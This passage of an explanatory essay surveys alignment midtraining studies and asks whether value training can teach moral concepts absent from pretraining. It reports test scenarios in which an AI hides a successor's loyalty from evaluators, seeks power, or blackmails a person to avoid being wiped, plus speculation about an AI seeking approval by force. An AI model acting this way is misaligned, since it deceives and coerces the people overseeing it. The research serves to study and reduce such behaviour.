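- **Aligned:** natural text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which an AI behaves well.

The test consists of 4,174 questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from material on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators.

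Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcasts. For each of these questions, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the good choice, and about as many in which it makes the bad one. The documents imitate forms such as research papers, news stories and film plots, and they explain why the AI rejected the other option. The remaining 1,503 questions come from a textbook and have no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to new situations.

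Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, about two million conversations followed by DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action; random guessing would give 50%.

| Text about AI | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
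| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned, last 1% of training | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned, last 1% of training | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding aligned text helped much more. When the model was tested before post-training, adding aligned text throughout pretraining had multiplied the odds of a good choice by about 8 on the article questions and by about 10 on the textbook questions, even though the model had seen no documents matching the textbook questions. Adding misaligned text throughout had only a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions.

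The gap between natural and filtered text may be slightly exaggerated. The researchers averaged scores over both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" would score exactly 50%, and the natural model had the strongest preference for one position.

### After post-training

Post-training narrowed the differences but didn't remove them. It made the model with aligned text throughout slightly worse, from 9% to 13% on the article questions. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which were mainly about users asking for dangerous or toxic material, and the test, which is about an AI deceiving its developers or seeking power.

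Surprisingly, the model with misaligned text throughout ended with a lower rate of bad choices than the natural one, 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues compare this with the 4chan experiment, in which a model that had learned more about toxicity was easier to correct. But the models that received misaligned text only late in training ended at about 45%, well above the natural model. If the comparison is right, it must matter that the model was trained on the bad examples early or in large numbers, since midtraining alone supplied only about a tenth as many. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, so chance could also explain some of the differences. They had no explanation for why the rate of bad choices in the model with misaligned text throughout fell early in midtraining, while it was still receiving misaligned documents.

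They also conclude that developers can wait until midtraining, roughly the last tenth of training, to add aligned text and still get most of the benefit. Before post-training, models that saw the text only from midtraining did even better than models that saw it throughout. After post-training, they kept only about half of the gain on the article questions, with a rate of 24% compared with 13% for the models that saw it throughout. With a system prompt that told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, they kept about four fifths. Adding the same amount of aligned text in the last 1% of training worked better than spreading it through midtraining. Developers can therefore try this on a finished base model for a small fraction of the cost of training a new one.

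### A new concept or a new expectation

The documents about well-behaved AI could have taught the model new concepts, such as deceiving one's overseers. Or they could have changed which familiar behaviour the model expects from an AI, without adding any concepts. In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, the second possibility would correspond to raising the prior of a meaning already in the hypothesis space.

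The two sets of documents describe largely the same situations and options but differ in what the AI does. When added late, one set lowered the rate on article questions to 1% and the other raised it to 74%. A concept that both sets contain can't explain this difference, so expectation must account for most of it.

It is harder to say whether the documents also taught the models to tell good actions from bad ones. The natural model's 45% is close to the 50% that a model would score if it couldn't tell them apart. But the filtered model, which had trained on very little text about AI, chose the misaligned action on only 22% of the textbook questions. Even if it always chose well when it could tell the options apart and guessed otherwise, it must have told them apart on at least 56% of the questions. Text about people who lie, cheat and grab power was presumably enough to teach it this. By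 the same calculation, the model with aligned text throughout told them apart on at least 88%. Some of the difference could be because the added documents taught it to recognise more of the bad options, or the filtered model may have recognised them and sometimes chosen them anyway.

A model that understands the difference between aligned and misaligned behavior very well can score at either extreme. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when Tice and colleagues told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. Their own models could also still take on the misaligned character. When they fine-tuned these models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sports, the aligned model became broadly misaligned like the others. The documents had made the misaligned character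 less likely by default, but had not made it harder to bring out with bad examples.

The new expectation also seems to have been fairly specific. Tice and colleagues tried other midtraining documents, including classic novels rewritten to give the characters a kind AI companion, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI. These worked much less well than the documents about the test scenarios. If the model had learned from them to expect good behaviour from AI in general, it should have benefited more. However, the stories are mostly plot and scenery, and Tice and colleagues accept that the main documents may have worked so well because they resembled the test.

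The odd result for misaligned text is the best evidence that the documents added to the model's stock of concepts. If long exposure to that text gave the model a clearer representation of misbehaviour, post-training had a better target. Researchers could test this by checking, before post-training, whether probes detect deceptive plans better in the misaligned model than in the natural one.

### From choosing a letter to acting

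In this test, a model chooses between two lettered options, and its choice may not predict what it would do with access to a company's email. The wording of the options could also reveal the answer. In many of the published examples, the misaligned option ends with an excuse that starts with "since", while the aligned one accepts a downside with "even though". The textbook questions have the same author and form, so they cover new situations but not a new kind of test.

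OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a harder test of the same documents. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, a second on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

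On the two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than in the original study. On most of the chat tests, which covered behavior such as deceiving users and breaking OpenAI's published rules for its models, the aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same. The aligned copy did better on a test of blackmail, and the misaligned copy did better on one about concern for people's well-being. The three copies showed no consistent differences when they worked as agents.

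Both copies that had trained on documents did at least as well on every chat test as the third copy, which had not. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the whole subject of alignment more salient. If so, the benefit came from what the two sets of documents have in common, such as descriptions of the dilemmas, and not from how the AI in them behaved. That would be closer to adding to the model's inventory of concepts than to giving it a new expectation of how an AI behaves. The benefit did not carry over to the agent tests.

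### Explaining the values first

The documents in these two studies mostly show an AI making one choice in one situation. Developers can also train a model on documents that explain the values they intend, and then on examples of behaviour. Chloe Li and others call their version "model spec midtraining", after the "spec" in which a developer sets out how its model should behave.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained a base model, before any chat training, on documents about the constitution it wrote for Claude and on stories of admirable AIs. In one test, the model learns from a company's emails that the company is about to wipe it and that the person responsible is having an affair. The training lowered the rate of blackmail in this test from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations,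 so their resemblance to the test explains less of the improvement than it does in the study by Tice and colleagues.

Kutasov and colleagues also think the documents work by changing what the model expects. In their view, a model whose safety training didn't cover such a situation treats it as the opening of a dramatic story and acts the way AIs in stories do. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This makes sense if post-training had attached good conduct to one character and left the model's expectations of other AIs mostly unchanged.

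The same work shows that examples teach more when they include an explanation. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases in which an AI passed up a similar chance to misbehave reduced its misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. An AI that ignores a chance to blackmail someone might be principled or might just be busy with its assigned task, and a stated reason rules out one of these explanations.

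The gains from Anthropic's constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's gains mostly disappeared. This could be because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct solutions.

A model can also learn about a value without acting on it. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented blog posts, emails and research papers about a Gemini with certain virtues. Early versions could name the virtues when asked to list important values but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After weeks of failed attempts, later versions improved on most of the behavioural tests.

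### Documents against a few contrary examples

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) sets up a case in which the fine-tuning examples alone can't determine which of two rules a model learns. The task is to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The researchers trained one model on documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter, which, for instance, gives priority to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. They trained another on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favour the same crew.

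When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents took the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had determined how the models interpreted the examples. But when 164 of the examples, or 2%, favoured price over the charter, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

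Baines and colleagues stress how little text it took to override 190 million tokens of documents. A Bayesian learner would respond the same way. Suppose the documents make the charter nine times as probable a motive as profit, and that a charter-follower wrongly picks the cheaper crew 5% of the time while a profit-seeker picks it 95% of the time. Each example of that choice then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 19, so two of them turn odds of 9 to 1 for the charter into about 40 to 1 against it. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so they don't change the odds. Documents that work by raising a prior can therefore decide between motives only while the examples don't strongly favour one.

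The charter also allows a more direct test of adding to a model's concepts, because no model could have known it from pretraining. In another experiment, the examples clearly favoured the charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, complied with the other two 53% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had not, so the documents had supplied something that the examples lacked. However, some of the documents contained worked cases of those two clauses, and the gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced these cases with general descriptions. The researchers also invented a "Python 4" with its own rules. After fine-tuning on examples of some of these rules, models followed the rules that appeared only in documents less often.

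### Values from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, put the explanations into pretraining. They inserted a short first-person comment into about 10% of the training documents, choosing equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Each comment discusses the preceding text in light of a written constitution and cites the relevant articles. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, adding the comments either from the beginning or only at the end.

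On moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, the model with early comments made risky choices 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments, which did no better than a model with none. Tice and colleagues had found that late documents worked nearly as well or better when tested before post-training, but their documents described situations much like those in the test. Late in training, it may be easier to change what a model expects in familiar situations than to give it values that extend to unfamiliar ones. The advantage of early comments was only about 4 points in a smaller model with less training, and at both sizes it was again measured with two-choice questions. It also depended on post-training with answers in the same style as the comments. Late comments were enough to make the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

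Minder and colleagues also removed from post-training every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited that article, at 21% of the usual rate on average, while the model without comments never did. The remaining examples couldn't have taught the model that article, so it must have learned it in pretraining. Citing an article is easier than acting on it, but this result shows that post-training can bring out something learned in pretraining without a single example of it.

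## Value concepts that the training text lacks

Minder and colleagues' model could cite an article of its constitution that never came up in post-training, because it had met that article in pretraining. This can't happen with a value that nobody had written about by the time the training text ends. Some of the concepts that people will want AI models to judge conduct by may not have a name yet, or may appear so seldom in text that a model learns nothing usable about them. As an argument, the worry runs like this:

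1. A few examples can only select a concept from the inventory that pretraining left in the model.
2. Value training is small beside pretraining, so it can't add much to that inventory.
3. The inventory lacks some value concepts (concepts for judging conduct or outcomes) that developers would want the model to use.
4. Value training will therefore settle on the nearest concept the model does have.

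If this is right, the mistake could be hard to notice, because the nearest concept may classify nearly every example correctly. But no step in the argument is obviously true. The claim about gaps is the easiest to check against history, since some words for serious wrongs are less than a century old.

### Two wrongs that got their names late

The Polish-Jewish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1942, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, and first used it in print in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944). He combined the Greek *genos*, meaning race or tribe, with a Latin ending for killing, and defined the word as the destruction of a nation or an ethnic group. "New conceptions require new terms," he wrote, but he also said that this one stood for an old practice in its modern form. Winston Churchill had already spoken of a crime without a name. People could evidently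 recognise the practice before they had the word, and Lemkin's definition used only words that his readers knew.

"Sexual harassment" is more recent still. In the 1970s an American university employee, Carmita Wood, left her job because a professor was harassing her. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she said she had left for "personal reasons", and the office turned her down. Women who took up her case planned a public meeting about such behaviour and needed a name for the behaviour to put in the advertisement, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

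The philosopher Miranda Fricker made this case well known as an example of what she calls hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts makes it unfairly hard for some people to understand their own experiences. According to Martina Fürst (2023), Wood could not understand the experience or explain it to others until someone supplied the missing concept.

The insurance claim is a human version of the last step in the argument. Wood had no suitable category for her reason, so it went under the nearest one, and the office reached the wrong decision. Other available categories, such as flirting or office humour, would have been worse, because they present the same behaviour as harmless.

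The first step is harder to defend, though, because Wood's supporters did form the concept, and they seem to have grouped the behaviour together before they had a name for it. Critics of Fricker add that women of colour had resisted workplace harassment earlier, which her account overlooks, so some people may have had the idea long before Wood's supporters did. People can have a concept that most published text lacks. Since a model learns mainly from published text, this makes gaps in its concepts more likely, but it doesn't follow that examples can't fill them.

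### Teaching "genocide" to a model from 1930

The training data for talkie ends in 1930, before anyone had used either term in its present sense, though some later text slipped through the filters. Suppose a developer wanted to teach it the concept of genocide by labelling cases, and its nearest existing concepts were "mass killing" and "persecution of a people".

| Case | Genocide | Mass killing | Persecution |
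|---|---|---|---|
| An army kills an ethnic group in order to wipe it out | yes | yes | yes |
| A robber kills a traveller | no | no | no |
| A government takes away a group's children so that the group will die out | yes | no | yes |
| A government bars a group from owning land, to enrich its neighbours | no | no | yes |
| An army kills everyone in a city to frighten other cities into surrender | no | yes | no |

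The army that wipes out an ethnic group and the robber who kills a traveller fit all three concepts. Any number of similar cases would leave the developer's meaning open. The stolen children rule out "mass killing" but leave "persecution", and it takes the land law to rule that out as well. (International law counts the forcible transfer of a group's children as genocide if the intent is to destroy the group.)

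Neither of talkie's two concepts now fits all the cases. If they were the only ones with a prior above zero, Xu and Tenenbaum's learner would have no hypothesis left. A real network could instead combine concepts into "persecution that aims to end a group's existence", which fits every row. People wrote a great deal before 1930 about persecution, intentions and the disappearance of peoples, so talkie very probably has all the parts and lacks only their combination. A sentence like Lemkin's might supply that combination faster than any list of cases.

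"Sexual harassment" could be harder to teach, even though both words are old. Text from before 1930 contains plenty of bosses and secretaries, but much of it presumably treats a boss's advances as courtship or comedy. A model trained on it would have learned a good deal about the behaviour, but also that it is acceptable. As with Rule and Piantadosi's example of relativity, the learner's existing beliefs could get in the way, because a few examples labelled "wrong" would have to outweigh all those stories.

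### How long a near miss survives

The table assumes that the developer chose the examples well. Suppose instead that the examples are random, and that the model's nearest concept agrees with the intended one in 95% of cases. The probability that the nearest concept fits all n examples is then 0.95ⁿ. For 20 examples this is 0.36, so more than a third of the time the examples contain no evidence against the wrong concept. For 100 examples it is 0.006.

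Evidence against the nearest concept will lead a learner to the intended one only if the learner can form it. The learner can instead keep the nearest concept and memorise the exceptions. We can compare the two options by how many bits each takes. Memorising the exceptions requires specifying which examples they are. With 5 exceptions among 100 examples, there are about 75 million possible lists, so specifying one takes log₂ 75,000,000, or about 26 bits.

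| Random examples | Chance that the wrong concept fits them all | Expected exceptions | Bits to list the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 5 | 26 |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 50 | 282 |

Suppose the intended concept is the wrong one plus a single extra condition, such as "with the aim of ending the group's existence". If the model could pick this condition from an inventory of 10,000 concepts, specifying it would take log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits. A learner that prefers the shortest description, as CompressARC does, would memorise the exception after 20 examples and switch to the intended concept by 100. If the condition involved something the model doesn't represent, and took 5,000 bits to specify, the list of exceptions would still be far shorter than the condition after 1,000 examples.

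Networks don't literally count bits this way, but the calculation shows why a gap in the inventory can be partial. In this calculation, a model that memorises exceptions gets every training example right but still misjudges about 5% of new cases. Those errors will be concentrated in particular kinds of cases. For example, a model that takes "genocide" to mean mass killing will miss every case in which nobody dies.

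Developers can choose examples deliberately instead of at random. A single case like the stolen children is as useful as about 20 random ones, the average number needed to find one disagreement. But to choose such a case, developers have to guess which wrong concept the model is using.

### Old values in a modern model

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built 18 language models meant to represent moral history. Each century from the 13th to the 21st has one model with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. They worried that AI systems trained on today's preferences could lock in today's moral mistakes, and they wanted training methods that could keep up with moral change or even anticipate it.

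The ProgressGym models can't show whether examples can teach a moral concept that arose after the century a model represents. Each model started as Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on modern text, and was then trained further on one century's writing. Another modern model, Mistral-7B, had cleaned up the old documents and translated them into present-day English. Qiu and colleagues also removed moral questions that depended on relatively new terms, which was sensible for comparing centuries but left out the questions needed to test whether a model can learn a later concept.

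The output still sounds modern. Asked how God and the king are related, the 13th-century model began one sentence with "In many monarchies" and described the king as "often considered" to be God's appointee, which is how an outsider would summarise the belief. Qiu and colleagues also scored every model on 19 aspects of its values, and the scores for moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, barely changed over the nine centuries. They suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the models' shared starting point seems at least as good an explanation. They also acknowledge that the models reflect historical values only to a limited extent.

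ProgressGym also tests methods for predicting how values will change. One method records which of two answers to a question each century's model prefers, as +1 or −1, and continues the trend. If the preference was −1 in one century and +1 in the next, a straight line gives +3 for the century after, which the method treats as a strong preference. The best version of this method scored 31.3 out of 45 on a test of closeness to later centuries' values. Learning each century's preferences in turn, without extending the trend, scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

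Even a much better version could only extend past trends on questions that someone had thought to ask. For example, nobody can plot a trend in attitudes to sexual harassment until someone has grouped the behaviours under one concept. Qiu and colleagues see this as a basic difficulty for learning moral progress from data, because new concepts seem to have driven so much of that progress, and they suggest using AI to help with moral philosophy. A model trained from scratch on old text, like talkie, would be a much better subject for the narrower question of what examples can teach.

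### Plans that need the concept to be there already

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on which concepts the AI has learned. John Wentworth describes one, "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Researchers first find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to aim for, such as human values or what the user intends. They then find the general-purpose process the AI uses to search for ways to reach a goal. Finally, they rewire that process so that the concept becomes its goal.

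The plan assumes that such a search process exists and that the AI has the right concept. Wentworth bases the second assumption on a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners in the same world tend to form many of the same concepts. He thinks researchers probably won't find the target ready-made and will have to write it in the AI's own "concept-language". He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in that language than "human values".

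*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) objects that an AI's concepts could correspond to what people care about and still be very fuzzy. This is perhaps the more realistic danger. A fuzzy concept would be good enough for ordinary cases, but a powerful search would look for the action that scores highest on it, and that action is likely to be unusual. Wentworth himself doesn't think the plan is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

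Having the concept may not be enough either. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one commenter gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. If someone changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, the shortcuts that make it strong would no longer help, because they are all about winning. Similarly, an AI might represent human values well but be poor at working out how an action would affect them in the long run. In reply to another commenter's objection about shortcuts, Wentworth argues that many useful ones depend on the environment rather than the goal.

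The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed something similar in 2023 for future AI that would learn roughly as a brain does. Such an AI would assign a value to each thought and act on the thoughts it values most. Once it had learned the concept "human flourishing" from human language, developers would find the matching internal activity and give it a very high value. Plans that involve human flourishing would then appeal to the AI, much as anything to do with the moon appeals to someone who has come to love it.

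To find the concept, developers might record which activity occurs when a character in a video says the words "human flourishing". But that activity might represent a person saying those words, or a person saying them in a video, rather than the concept. The researcher faces the same ambiguity as the linguist in Quine's rabbit example. Byrnes suggests checking when else the activity occurs and what it connects to, which should at least rule out the cruder mistakes.

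Byrnes also thinks that the target has to be a single concept in the AI's picture of the world, rather than a thought with many steps, so he preferred "human flourishing" to a long definition of total wellbeing across all sentient beings. His plan therefore depends more heavily on the AI's inventory of concepts than Wentworth's does. By the end of 2025, he saw severe and possibly unsolvable problems with the plan (*My AGI safety research*, 2025). He particularly disliked how it clashes with continuous learning, in which an AI keeps revising its concepts after developers have attached value to one of them. "Human flourishing" might split into several diverging concepts, and nobody would control which of them the AI went on valuing.

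### Whether shared concepts must come first

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to give them the same values. In one example, a young child and an adult share out juice. Young children tend to think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and the adult may therefore agree that equal shares are fair but disagree about whether the juice has been divided equally.

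More training in fairness wouldn't settle that quarrel, so the example shows that a value can fail because a concept unrelated to morality is missing. It gives weaker support to the claim that shared concepts must always come first. If the adult pours and the child chooses a glass, both can be satisfied, although the child still doesn't understand volume. A rule about who decides can sometimes replace a shared concept. This may be one reason to aim for what the user intends, as Wentworth suggests. A model that lacks the concept of sexual harassment could still act well if it could tell that the employee objects and took the objection seriously.

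Rane and colleagues' remedies are to connect words with sight, sound and other senses, and to let people and AI systems sort out misunderstandings in conversation, as people do with each other. They point out that training on human ratings acts on behaviour, and that nobody knows exactly how it affects a model's concepts. Conversation has an advantage over a fixed set of examples, because the teacher can learn from each misunderstanding which wrong concept the learner is using. For example, the developer who had to guess that talkie had taken the intended concept to be "mass killing" could ask it about a case in which nobody dies.

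### Building a concept or only bringing it out

The claim that value training can only select among concepts the model already has faces three fairly good replies. Developers can combine existing concepts, as in the genocide example. They can explain a new concept in words, as they do when they add documents about an AI's intended values before value training. Or they can keep training until the model forms the concept. Each method adds information that a handful of labelled cases doesn't contain, and how much information is needed depends on what the model already represents.

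Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a way to say when training has created something. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. For two possible answers a and b, the best solution satisfies

log (new odds of a over b) = log (original odds) + (reward for a − reward for b) / β

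where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a question describes a manager who keeps commenting on an employee's body, and the original model calls this harmless 1,000 times for every time it calls it a wrong against her. The better answer earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the better answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so they go from 1 in 1,000 to 22 to 1 in its favour. If they had started at one in a trillion, they would still be only about one in 45 million. Had they started at zero, no reward would change them, just as no example can rescue a meaning with a prior of zero.

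In practice, language models give nearly every possible text some tiny probability. Li and Liu therefore look at what a model can actually produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support. Elicitation makes behaviour within this range more frequent, and creation extends the range. They distinguish four situations:

| Original model's behaviour | What training has to do |
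|---|---|
| Already common | make it more reliable |
| Rare, but turns up in a large number of samples | make it frequent |
| Depends on a chain of unlikely steps | add search, tools or rewards for the steps in between |
| Practically never occurs | bring in new information |

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation* is a position paper with no experiments, but it helps assess the claim that value training is too small to add concepts. Li and Liu argue that what training can add depends on where the training answers come from, rather than on the size of the training or the type of algorithm. Training on the model's own answers mostly makes some of its existing behaviour more common, whereas answers written by people or a stronger model can contain something that the original model would never have produced. Size also matters less than it might seem, since a small number of contrary examples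 overrode a huge body of documents in Baines and colleagues' charter experiment.

One test for elicitation is to ask the original model the same question many times and see whether the desired answer ever appears. This works for a difficult proof but poorly for moral verdicts, because a model that guesses between "acceptable" and "wrong" will be right half the time. Better evidence is an answer that gives the right reason, or a pattern of verdicts that only the intended concept would produce.

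Training for longer is also risky. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that the kind of reinforcement learning he expects in brain-like AI tends to fit the AI's motives too closely to the reward, including its errors and odd cases. If human approval is part of the reward, the AI may form a new concept that is precise but wrong, and want approval by any means, including force.

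All three replies also assume that the people training the model have the concept. Raters in 1965 would probably have marked many cases of sexual harassment as harmless, and more of their ratings would have taught a model to reproduce that mistake more exactly. Definitions and well-chosen cases may well be enough if only the model lacks the concept, but if the raters lack it too, nobody can write the definition yet. The most a developer can do then is build a model that will accept the concept once people develop it.

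### Signs that a concept is missing

A developer who has the concept can look for signs that the model lacks it, such as slow learning. If a model needs 20 examples to learn "cruel" and 20,000 to learn some other value concept, it probably had to build the second concept or memorise its cases. Researchers have clearly seen slow learning with missing factual and technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were slow to learn dangerous biology, and talkie needed far more examples than a prompt can hold to make progress with programming. The comparison seems untested for value concepts, and it would need care because a model can be slow for other reasons, such as misreading the cases or having learned the opposite verdict.

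Memorised exceptions are another sign. A model that has stored the stolen children as a special case will label that example correctly but miss a close variation, such as a government that prevents a group from having children. Raventós and colleagues' small transformers did something similar when they had trained on only a few tasks. Those tasks were arithmetic, however, and someone would have to write pairs of cases to find the same pattern in moral judgements.

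The third sign is failure on new combinations of familiar features. The charter experiment comes closest to testing this for rules of conduct. Examples of some clauses conveyed little about the rest, and documents about the charter supplied part of what was missing. But the charter was about crews and voyages, and it could be stated with ordinary concepts such as "fewest" and "qualified".

Researchers could look for all three signs by giving talkie and its modern twin the same labelled cases of sexual harassment, in settings that a reader in 1930 would recognise. If the twin learned from 20 cases and talkie did not, they could add a one-sentence definition. If talkie then did as well as the twin, it already had the parts of the concept and lacked only their combination. If talkie still sorted new cases by whether they resembled courtship, the definition would not have been enough, and researchers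 could next train it further on accounts written by the women concerned.
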